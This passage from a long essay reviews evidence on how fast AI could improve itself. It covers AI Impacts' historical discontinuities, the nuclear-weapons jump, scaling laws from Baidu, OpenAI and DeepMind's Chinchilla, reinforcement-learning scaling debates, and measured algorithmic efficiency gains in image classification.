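AI Impacts calls a jump of ten years or more a moderate discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a large one. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since a surprising point is less remarkable when the record is noisy or sparse. A jump that only catches up with the trend does not count, so if a century passes without progress and then the whole century's expected gain comes at once, the method gives a discontinuity of zero.

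### Ten large jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported that ten events had produced large and robust discontinuities. In the table, "superconductor" means a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature.

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | About 8,500 |
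| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About a fifth of its weight | – | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 455 knots | 35,000 knots | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 17 km | 42 km | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 |
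| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 ft | 3,501 ft | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight, with TNT as 1 | 1.85 | 4,500 | About 6,800 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 288 knots | 10,000 knots | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 35 K | 93 K | 140 |

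Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, some pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai. Another 48 events came at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the trends were too unclear for this to mean much.

Most of the group's published totals are consistent, though Grace's opening mentions 37 trends while her summary and the main results use 38. The ten, five and 48 events add up to 63, and these produced 88 discontinuities because one event can break several records. The ten events produced 14 large robust discontinuities because the pyramid counts in three trends for height, the flight in one for passengers and one for military payloads, and the *Great Eastern* in one for tonnage and one for displacement. These 14 fall in 12 of the 38 trends, or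 32 per cent.

The number of years of progress that a jump represents is a poor guide to its importance. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words and worked for about a month. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Grace's account of the 1919 transatlantic flight shows how smooth progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly what ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. But aeroplanes did not have the range until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement in their speed entered the transatlantic record at once.

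The missile had to produce a larger jump, because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight and so needs a speed of around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, anyone who followed both trends could have predicted that delivery speeds would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. In both cases, the jump surprised only people who followed just the record for crossing the ocean.

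The *Great Eastern* is a more awkward case for the method. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it for the Far Eastern trade, which never had enough traffic for a ship that size. It ran at a loss for years and later laid telegraph cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in that record.

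But the warships' growth had been closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the 17 discontinuities the group had found in the two warship trends disappear. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years after the *Great Eastern*.

Yudkowsky's example of chip designers who run on their own chips also produces hyperbolic growth. AI Impacts assumes linear or exponential trends, so its method would record this growth as several discontinuities even though it was smooth. A count of jumps therefore doesn't show whether progress accelerated by feeding on itself or came from a series of lucky inventions.

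AI Impacts expected penicillin's effect to show up in the record of syphilis, one of its main early uses. But US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use, and the group found no jump between 1916 and 2015 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The previous drug seems to have worked about as well when patients took it, but it was terrible to take. Penicillin's biggest improvement was probably in making treatment easier to bear, which nobody had measured over time.

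### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a sudden technological leap, and their jump in explosive power per kilogram was enormous. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, which dates from around the year 800, rates about 0.5, and the strongest explosive of 1942 rated 1.85. That is growth of 0.115 per cent a year, or one doubling every 605 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 rated about 4,500, a further 11.25 doublings, which would have taken 6,805 years at the old rate rather than three.

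A straight line fitted to the same three numbers would give a jump of 3.8 million years. No plausible curve makes the jump small, but the exact figure means very little.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguished the jump to nuclear weapons in the table from the one in Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to Fermi's pile. The pile is a single object that goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as it reaches critical mass. The jump in the table is between kinds of weapon, and older explosives also worked by chain reactions. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there was no source of energy in between. Grace saw no obvious counterpart to this in AI.

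She also considered whether the jump between technologies happened because critical mass ruled out weak nuclear weapons. Critical mass can explain only a small part of the jump, because fission was not discovered until 1938. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually from then until 1945, each year would have added roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

The sudden increase in effort matters more for Yudkowsky's purpose. Grace (2015) noted that physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939, and that within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of its 1943 GDP on making one. She summarised the story as slow progress followed by a huge pile of money. Spending on explosives research had presumably been far lower before, but without a figure for it nobody can calculate how much the return on each dollar changed.

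The jump disappears when explosives are compared by cost, because early nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional ones. AI Impacts estimated, in 2014 dollars, that the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 from TNT itself at 1920 prices and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate. The same power cost about $16,800 from an additional plutonium bomb in 1946, or $111,000 if the price includes the whole project. These estimates are rough, and they understate the cost of conventional bombs because they count only the explosive. Nuclear explosives did eventually become cheap, at very roughly $400 for recent American weapons.

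AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is more likely to be continuous on the metrics people care about most, because people search hardest for improvements there and can usually find plenty of small ones. The makers of explosives cared less about power per unit of weight than about power per dollar.

### What the past implies for AI

Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The 32 per cent figure can't be used directly as the chance of a jump in AI, because the researchers chose technologies that looked discontinuous. They describe it as at best an upper bound for technology in general. They also had about fifty suggestions that they had not started or had not finished investigating.

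The number of discontinuities varied greatly with the type of metric. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, such as the height of buildings or the size of ships, which are desirable but not a product's whole purpose. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per worker, and they had two discontinuities between them, neither of them large. If AI follows the same pattern, one might expect its general usefulness to rise smoothly and particular skills to jump, though six trends are limited evidence.

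The 32 per cent covers whole histories, some thousands of years long. The average trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in any one year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. Pooling the years of all the trends lowers the rate to 0.02 per cent a year, because so many of those years are ancient ones with hardly any data. These rare jumps still accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend.

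A commenter in a later discussion of these base rates argued that even if a field has a 24 per cent chance of a big jump at some time in its history, the chance that the jump comes just as AI reaches roughly human ability could easily be 5 per cent.

Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In chess, only the 2008 jump stood out. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that trend was based on just two earlier years of results.

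Measuring jumps in years also makes the threshold harder to reach the faster a field moves. Ten years of progress meant a gain of only about 1 per cent in strength for an explosive in 1942, but 500 Elo points for a chess program. During a debate about OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, one participant calculated that a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the AI projects of the day, and would still have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. At that pace a "large" discontinuity would require an increase by a factor of more than 10^100. So the absence of large jumps in AI is weak evidence that AI won't surprise people.

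### A count without the selection, and the dispute over gradualism

Nuño Sempere, who had investigated ship sizes and voyages round the world in response to AI Impacts' appeal, tried to avoid the selection problem. In 2020 he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each and used his own judgement where there were no numbers. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the 19 discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies.

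Sempere's method has the opposite weakness, since it depends entirely on one reader's impressions. He suspected that his interest in the subject led him to see too many jumps. AI Impacts had studied eight of his 50 technologies. He had marked seven of these as big, but AI Impacts had found a discontinuity in only three of the eight, all of them large and robust.

Sempere guessed that a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or four in 50, roughly 10 per cent. The first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750, or after the start of the technology if that was later. That implies a yearly chance of about 1 per cent for technologies that have such a jump, and 0.1 per cent for technologies in general. For AI he raised the estimates to 30 per cent overall and 2 per cent a year, partly because of GPT-3, and admitted that he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

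Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about this history in a long dispute, parts of which MIRI published in late 2021. Christiano, a gradualist, expected an AI with an enormous effect on the world to follow slightly weaker ones with slightly smaller effects, because many people are competing to profit from each step. He expected world output to double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected the arrival of general intelligence to be a much sharper break. He thought smooth curves are easier to find in hindsight than to pick in advance, an argument similar to his 2013 objection to the outside view.

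A commenter who leaned towards gradualism went through Sempere's 12 big discontinuities and accepted nuclear weapons and spaceflight as jumps that came from exploiting new physics. He thought several others were either the first appearance of something few people had been working on, such as aviation, or the result of extra effort, such as radar. He doubted that the transistor design behind modern chips was a jump, because it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another participant added that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown at practically the same rate before and after that design was invented in 1959.

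Since AI was already attracting a lot of effort, the commenter expected few neglected tricks to remain. He thought the main disagreement was whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks do, as fission differs from burning. The history of other technologies can't settle that, because it includes both jumps of this kind and long smooth stretches, and doesn't show which kind of technology AI is.

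Another reader thought the distinction close to useless, because with enough digging someone can find a metric on which almost any development was continuous. He suggested asking whether the people affected had time to react, and whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is closer to Yudkowsky's reason for asking about jerkiness than a count of discontinuities is. But the answer depends on which people are considered, and nobody has compiled a history of technology on that basis.

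### A change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to a long-run trend for general AI ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, combines a model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

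This is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, which requires a jump of at least ten years' progress. At 8 points a year, such a jump would put a model about 80 points above the expected score. The rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 41 points, from 126 to 167. Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Even if all 17 points had come in a single step, Astra would be about one year ahead of the old trend.

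The index has accelerated once so far and has since climbed at a roughly steady rate. With data to 1 September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the step from GPT-5 to Astra works out at about 16.

A change in a trend's growth rate can matter more than a sudden jump. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. Such changes can be far larger than the one in Epoch's index. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year after 1987, compared with 0.41 before. The printing press is a closer parallel to the change in Epoch's index. Grace did not count it as a robust jump in the number of books, but afterwards the output of books doubled every 43 years instead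 of every 104, so growth was about 2.4 times as fast.

The index is limited evidence about returns. Because it averages many benchmarks, it can rise steadily even when individual skills jump. Spending on AI also grew quickly over the same years, so the faster climb could reflect better returns or more investment. Other researchers have used the index to estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself, which also requires a measure of effort.

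### Neurons and the later history of AI Impacts

AI Impacts came closest to measuring returns on cognition in a 2019 study of neuron counts. Survey participants read anonymous descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had about twice as many. Participants generally judged the animals with more neurons to behave more intelligently, although their answers varied widely. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that larger minds are more capable, and suggests that it holds across two differently organised kinds of brain. But the study only ranked four species by human impression. It does not show how much ability a doubling of neurons adds or whether the next doubling would add less, both of which Yudkowsky's curve for the size of minds would need.

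AI Impacts is now much smaller than it was in October 2023, when it had four full-time staff. It now lists all four as past contributors and names Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles. It is still based at MIRI and still collects evidence on when human-level AI might arrive, how quickly AI might develop near that point and what the economic effects might be. It publishes this evidence on its website, wiki and blog. It last updated the wiki copy of the discontinuity results in March 2021.

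## Scaling laws and the return on more computing power

Unlike AI Impacts, companies that train neural networks have a strong reason to track what progress costs, because a large training run is usually too expensive to repeat. To plan one, they train many smaller models, measure how the errors shrink as the inputs grow, and extrapolate. Researchers call the fitted formulas scaling laws. Each one is a curve from investment to output, which is what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013, though researchers fitted them to plan training runs rather than to answer him.

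### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues, at the research arm of the Chinese internet company Baidu, published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017. They thought that the search for better network designs depended on "unreliable epiphany", and that adding data and computing power was a less risky way to improve a product. They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size, looked for the best network size for each subset, and tested the results on data they had held back. The experiments would have taken a single graphics processor about fifty years.

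In every field the error followed a power law. If m is the amount of training data, the error is a × m^(−b), where a and b are constants, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies the error by a fixed factor. A larger exponent b means better returns. Theory had suggested an exponent of 0.5, at which four times the data would halve the error, or 1, at which twice the data would. Most of the measured exponents were far smaller.

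Loss measures a language model's error. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5 per cent, and a loss of 1.5 to 22 per cent.

| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Images: right label not among the top five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times as much |
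| Images: top guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech: wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation: wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | About 225 times |
| Language: loss on the next character | 0.094 | About 1,600 times |
| Language: loss on the next word | 0.066 | About 39,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Its largest figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, because the training sets for the word models differed in size by a factor of only 400. The rows are only roughly comparable because they use different measures of error.

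Hestness and colleagues reported that they found nothing that changed an exponent. Two quite different kinds of network had practically the same exponent on words. For characters, switching to another method of adjusting the network during training lowered the loss by about 5 per cent at every dataset size, which was worth about 1.7 times as much data. Such an improvement is worth the same multiple of the data at any size, and it doesn't make the next doubling any more productive.

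### A million times the computation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, fitted similar curves for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They thanked Paul Christiano, among others, for comments, but their subject was how to use a training budget. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48.

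The loss fell as a power law in each of three inputs as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. The formula for computation is

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050,

where L is the loss, C is the computation spent and C₀ is a constant, about 310 million petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day.

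Halving the loss requires increasing computation by a factor f such that f^0.050 = 2, so f is 2^20, or 1,048,576. Doubling computation lowers the loss by only 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. A laboratory that doubled its computation every six months would need ten years to halve the loss.

The factor of a million is sensitive to small errors in the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.057 with a less efficient way of training, which would put the factor at about 190,000. They also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other results, which would put it at about 380,000.

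The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because no model can predict text perfectly. It gives a loss of about 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day and half that, 1.33, at about a million. But Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7. Their recipe for dividing computing power between model size and training data used so little data that, beyond this point, the predicted loss would be lower than their own formula for data allowed.

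### What Chinchilla corrected

The computation in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A laboratory with more computation therefore has to divide the increase between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into size, so that with ten times the computation the model would grow about 5.5-fold and the text only 1.8-fold. Other laboratories followed this advice, and by early 2022 models with between 175 and 530 billion parameters had all been trained on about 300 billion tokens.

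Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They estimated the best split between model size and training text by picking the best model at each level of computation from many training curves, by varying model size at a fixed amount of computation, and by fitting one formula to all the results. The earlier work had put the exponents for size and data at 0.73 and 0.27. Each of the three methods gave nearly equal exponents, which means that the training text should double whenever the model size does.

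Hoffmann and colleagues thought the training schedule had contributed to the earlier, mistaken conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data. Training adjusts a model in steps, which should shrink towards the end of the run. If a researcher plans a run for 130 billion tokens and measures the loss after 20 billion, the steps are still large and the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there. Many of the earlier models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million, and the best balance between size and data shifts somewhat with scale.

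To test the new rule, DeepMind trained a model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as Gopher, its largest model, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Since the gain came from a better balance of parameters and text rather than more computation, it counts as progress in software. Later researchers used scaling laws to express such progress as an equivalent amount of computation.

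The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is a floor, an estimate of how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect model. Nothing can halve a loss of 2 if the floor is 1.69. But the part above the floor shrinks much faster than the earlier formula suggests. With the best split between size and data, it falls as computation to the power 0.15, so about 90 times the computation halves it.

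The apparent return on computation therefore depends heavily on the baseline from which loss is measured. Halving the total loss takes a million times as much computation, while halving its distance from the floor takes about 90 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might greatly improve quality.

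The floor is an estimate from one of the three methods, which fits less well at small scales. For a model with a trillion parameters, its recommended training set is 94 trillion tokens, compared with 21 trillion for the method based on training curves. The uncertainty range Hoffmann and colleagues reported for its size exponent is suspiciously narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455, and doesn't overlap with the range from either of the other methods. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partly reconstructed their data and challenged these ranges. The general pattern has held up better than the exact numbers. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes each doubling of model or data size as lowering the loss by only a few per cent.

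### Loss and ability

Scaling laws seem to confirm the premise of Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, that steady gains take exponentially more computation. Whether reinvestment would then fizzle depends on how much ability a given reduction in loss represents, and the loss data are compatible with very different answers.

If ability is the amount by which the loss has fallen, then on the 2020 formula each doubling of computation would add slightly less ability than the one before, and total ability would have a ceiling. That is worse than the logarithmic returns in the fizzle. If ability instead doubles each time the loss falls by 3.4 per cent, it would grow in proportion to computation, and an AI that spent its gains on more computation would keep growing exponentially, which is how Yudkowsky interpreted the record of the world economy. Both assumptions fit every measurement of loss equally well,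 so those measurements cannot show which is right.

Chinchilla gives some idea of how much test scores improve as loss falls. The losses in the table come from the fitted formula. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, of which DeepMind used 62.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
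| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU | 60.0 per cent | 67.6 per cent |
| BIG-bench | 54.4 per cent | 65.1 per cent |

A fall of about 3 per cent in the loss, or 19 per cent in the gap between the loss and its floor, came with gains of 8 to 11 points on the tests. Forecasters surveyed the year before had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Exam percentages also aren't a natural unit of ability, because the step from 60 to 68 may be easier or harder than the step from 90 to 98.

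Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss makes models better at useful tasks. They compared the smooth loss curve to economic growth, which doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

### Five fields with direct measures of performance

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, avoided the problem of translating loss into ability by studying fields where performance can be measured directly. For each field, they collected records of performance and computing power and fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

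| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88 per cent | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49 per cent | 104 |
| Weather | A third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73 to 94 per cent | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 87 per cent | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85 per cent | 33 |

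In all five fields, equal gains needed equal multiples of computing power, as in the fizzle argument. The reason is clear in chess and weather forecasting. If each player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six ahead has to consider a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

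The data don't show whether the returns are logarithmic. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which describe the same records about as well. A logarithm and a power law with a small exponent are hard to tell apart over the range of the data, but they diverge when extrapolated far beyond it.

The quality of the evidence varies. Only five of around 200 papers on protein folding contained enough information to estimate the computing power used. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two had too little data and Chevron's record contained implausible jumps. The percentages in the table are also easy to misread, because computing power and performance both rose for decades, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if one causes only part of the change in the other. Thompson and colleagues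 defended a causal reading by pointing to experiments in these fields. For example, before American weather forecasters ask for a faster machine, they test whether a model improves when it runs for longer than the schedule allows. Such tests show that computing power helps, but they don't establish that it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress in chess.

Hippke's experiment with the old program Rebel provides a check on the chess figure. Rebel gained roughly 120 points from modern hardware for each tenfold increase in computing power, half of the 242 points in the table. The difference probably comes largely from software that improved alongside the hardware. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledged this by counting the algorithms needed to use more computing power as part of computing power's contribution.

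### Value and investment

The economic value of better performance varies between fields. A third of a degree is a small improvement in a weather forecast, but one estimate puts the value of forecasts to the United States at $31.5 billion a year. An offshore oil well costs about $650 million on average, so a company may be willing to pay for ten times the computing power if it avoids a few dry holes. In chess, spending on hardware peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and has fallen since the machines won. An AI that reinvests its gains has to earn or save enough to pay for its next increase in computing power, and measures such as loss and Elo rating don't show whether it could.

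In the past, too, returns were poor but investment grew rapidly. Progress is steady when returns are logarithmic and investment grows exponentially. Computing power for chess grew by about 38 per cent a year, or tenfold in about seven years. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, that amounts to about 34 points a year, close to the 38 points that programs actually gained.

Cheaper chips, which came from outside the chess programs, made much of this growth in computing power possible. A self-improving AI would have to produce the growth itself. Thompson and colleagues warned that if chips stop getting cheaper, the cost of each equal step in performance will rise as fast as the computing power it needs.

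This only partly answers the 2013 question about hardware. For a given training method, the return on computation is regular enough that a laboratory can predict a large model's loss by training small ones. DeepMind successfully chose Chinchilla's size this way. Nobody has an equally reliable curve relating computation to general ability, let alone to the ability to do AI research. Scaling laws also leave out the computation researchers need for experiments, and this need may limit how quickly a laboratory can improve its software.

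### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Laboratories now also spend a great deal of computation on reinforcement learning and on generating answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model can also write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, and a longer chain takes more of what researchers call inference compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning as "the new scaling frontier".

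Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that improving models through reinforcement learning will take a great deal of compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses a chart that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school pupils. The score rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33 to about 66 per cent with 100 times more reinforcement learning. Ord took the second slope to be half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Later OpenAI models seemed broadly consistent with this.

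The figure of 10,000 is rough. If every hundredfold increase in training adds 33 points, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times the training. The difference is within the error of reading numbers off a chart, and either increase would be hard to pay for.

In his preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer chains of thought, and that it adds too little at a fixed length of answer to drive progress by itself. He said laboratories could scale it up so fast only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases of that size would soon be impractical. He also thought growth in pre-training had stalled, so most further gains from computation would have to come from longer thinking. He concluded that AI progress would be slower than people expected.

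A laboratory pays to train a model once, however many people use it, but it pays for inference with every answer, and longer thinking takes more inference. On a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can run only a hundredth as many copies of an AI that does research on AI if each copy thinks 100 times as long about each problem. If better thinking comes mainly from inference, the laboratory has to choose between a few very able researchers and many weaker ones.

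In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agreed with part of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, increasing inference compute often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. The new tasks that reinforcement learning makes possible tend to need long outputs.

Epoch AI disputed how long a new capability stays expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token from the newer model cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI put the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.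 The savings come from smaller models that imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips. Epoch AI cautioned that the small models are more brittle, that benchmarks may overstate their ability, and that the savings may slow.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right about cost, because Ord considers the price of the best performance available today and Epoch AI considers the price of matching it later. But the reply is weaker evidence about the return on hardware than it first appears. Much of the fall in cost comes from better software, and a fall in the price of a fixed result doesn't show that spending more on the newest models brings better returns.

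The other objection is to Ord's estimate itself. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart, and Ord had only a handful of points. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at first, since it was still a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI cited a study in which a better training method more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale than o1. If the same improvement were possible for OpenAI's models, 100 times more reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference. In the 2017 pattern, by contrast, better designs lowered the errors but didn't change the exponents. If software can change the slope in reinforcement learning, any measurement of the return on hardware there has to specify the software used.

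By September 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is limited evidence against Ord, because his argument is about what each further increase in spending buys. Ord has since asked whether using ten times as many tokens helps an AI as much as spending ten times as long on a task helps a person.

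## Algorithmic progress in image classification

Scaling laws hold the training method fixed, but training methods also improve. Grace had struggled to measure that improvement in percentages, so later researchers instead measured how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result. They can express this as a ratio and compare it with the growth in chip speed.

### Software progress as saved computation

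The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which computation would have to increase for an old method to perform as well as a new one. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI derives it from curves of each method's performance against computation on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose an old method scores 50 points with one unit of computation, 60 with 10 units and 70 with 100, while a new method scores 60 with one unit and 70 with 10. The old method needs ten times as much computation to match either of the new method's scores, so the gain, g, is 10. The new method's score with computation C equals the old method's score with computation g × C, which researchers call the effective compute.

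The gain is a single number only because the two lines are parallel. If the new method instead gained 12 points for each tenfold increase, it would score 52, 64 and 76 points with 1, 10 and 100 units. The old method would need about 1.6, 25 and 398 units for the same scores, so the gain would be 1.6, 2.5 or 4, depending on the score at which it is measured.

### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), working at OpenAI, made the first careful measurement of this kind for neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In their version, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 per cent of the test photographs. They trained public versions of 15 networks, including AlexNet, until each matched that figure, and counted the arithmetic operations each used.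 The designers of a sixteenth network, EfficientNet, supplied the numbers for it.

AlexNet needed 90 passes through the 1.28 million training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less computation in total. The table lists the networks that held the record in between. A figure below 1 means the network used more operations than AlexNet.

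| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Hernandez and Brown estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 if chips doubled in efficiency every two years, or about 25 if they doubled every 18 months, as Yudkowsky and Grace assumed. The lead of software over hardware therefore depends partly on which version of Moore's law one uses.

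The 44-fold estimate is also uncertain. AlexNet had reached 78.8 per cent accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the estimated gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for lowering the learning rate towards the end of training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. They counted only the final training run, so the estimate leaves out the computation used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design.

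Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure was too low, mainly because it starts with AlexNet. Matching AlexNet by enlarging earlier systems would have taken far more computation, and the figure leaves out that saving. As another example, they guessed that a 2013 game-playing system might have needed a thousand times as much computation, or more, to reach the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

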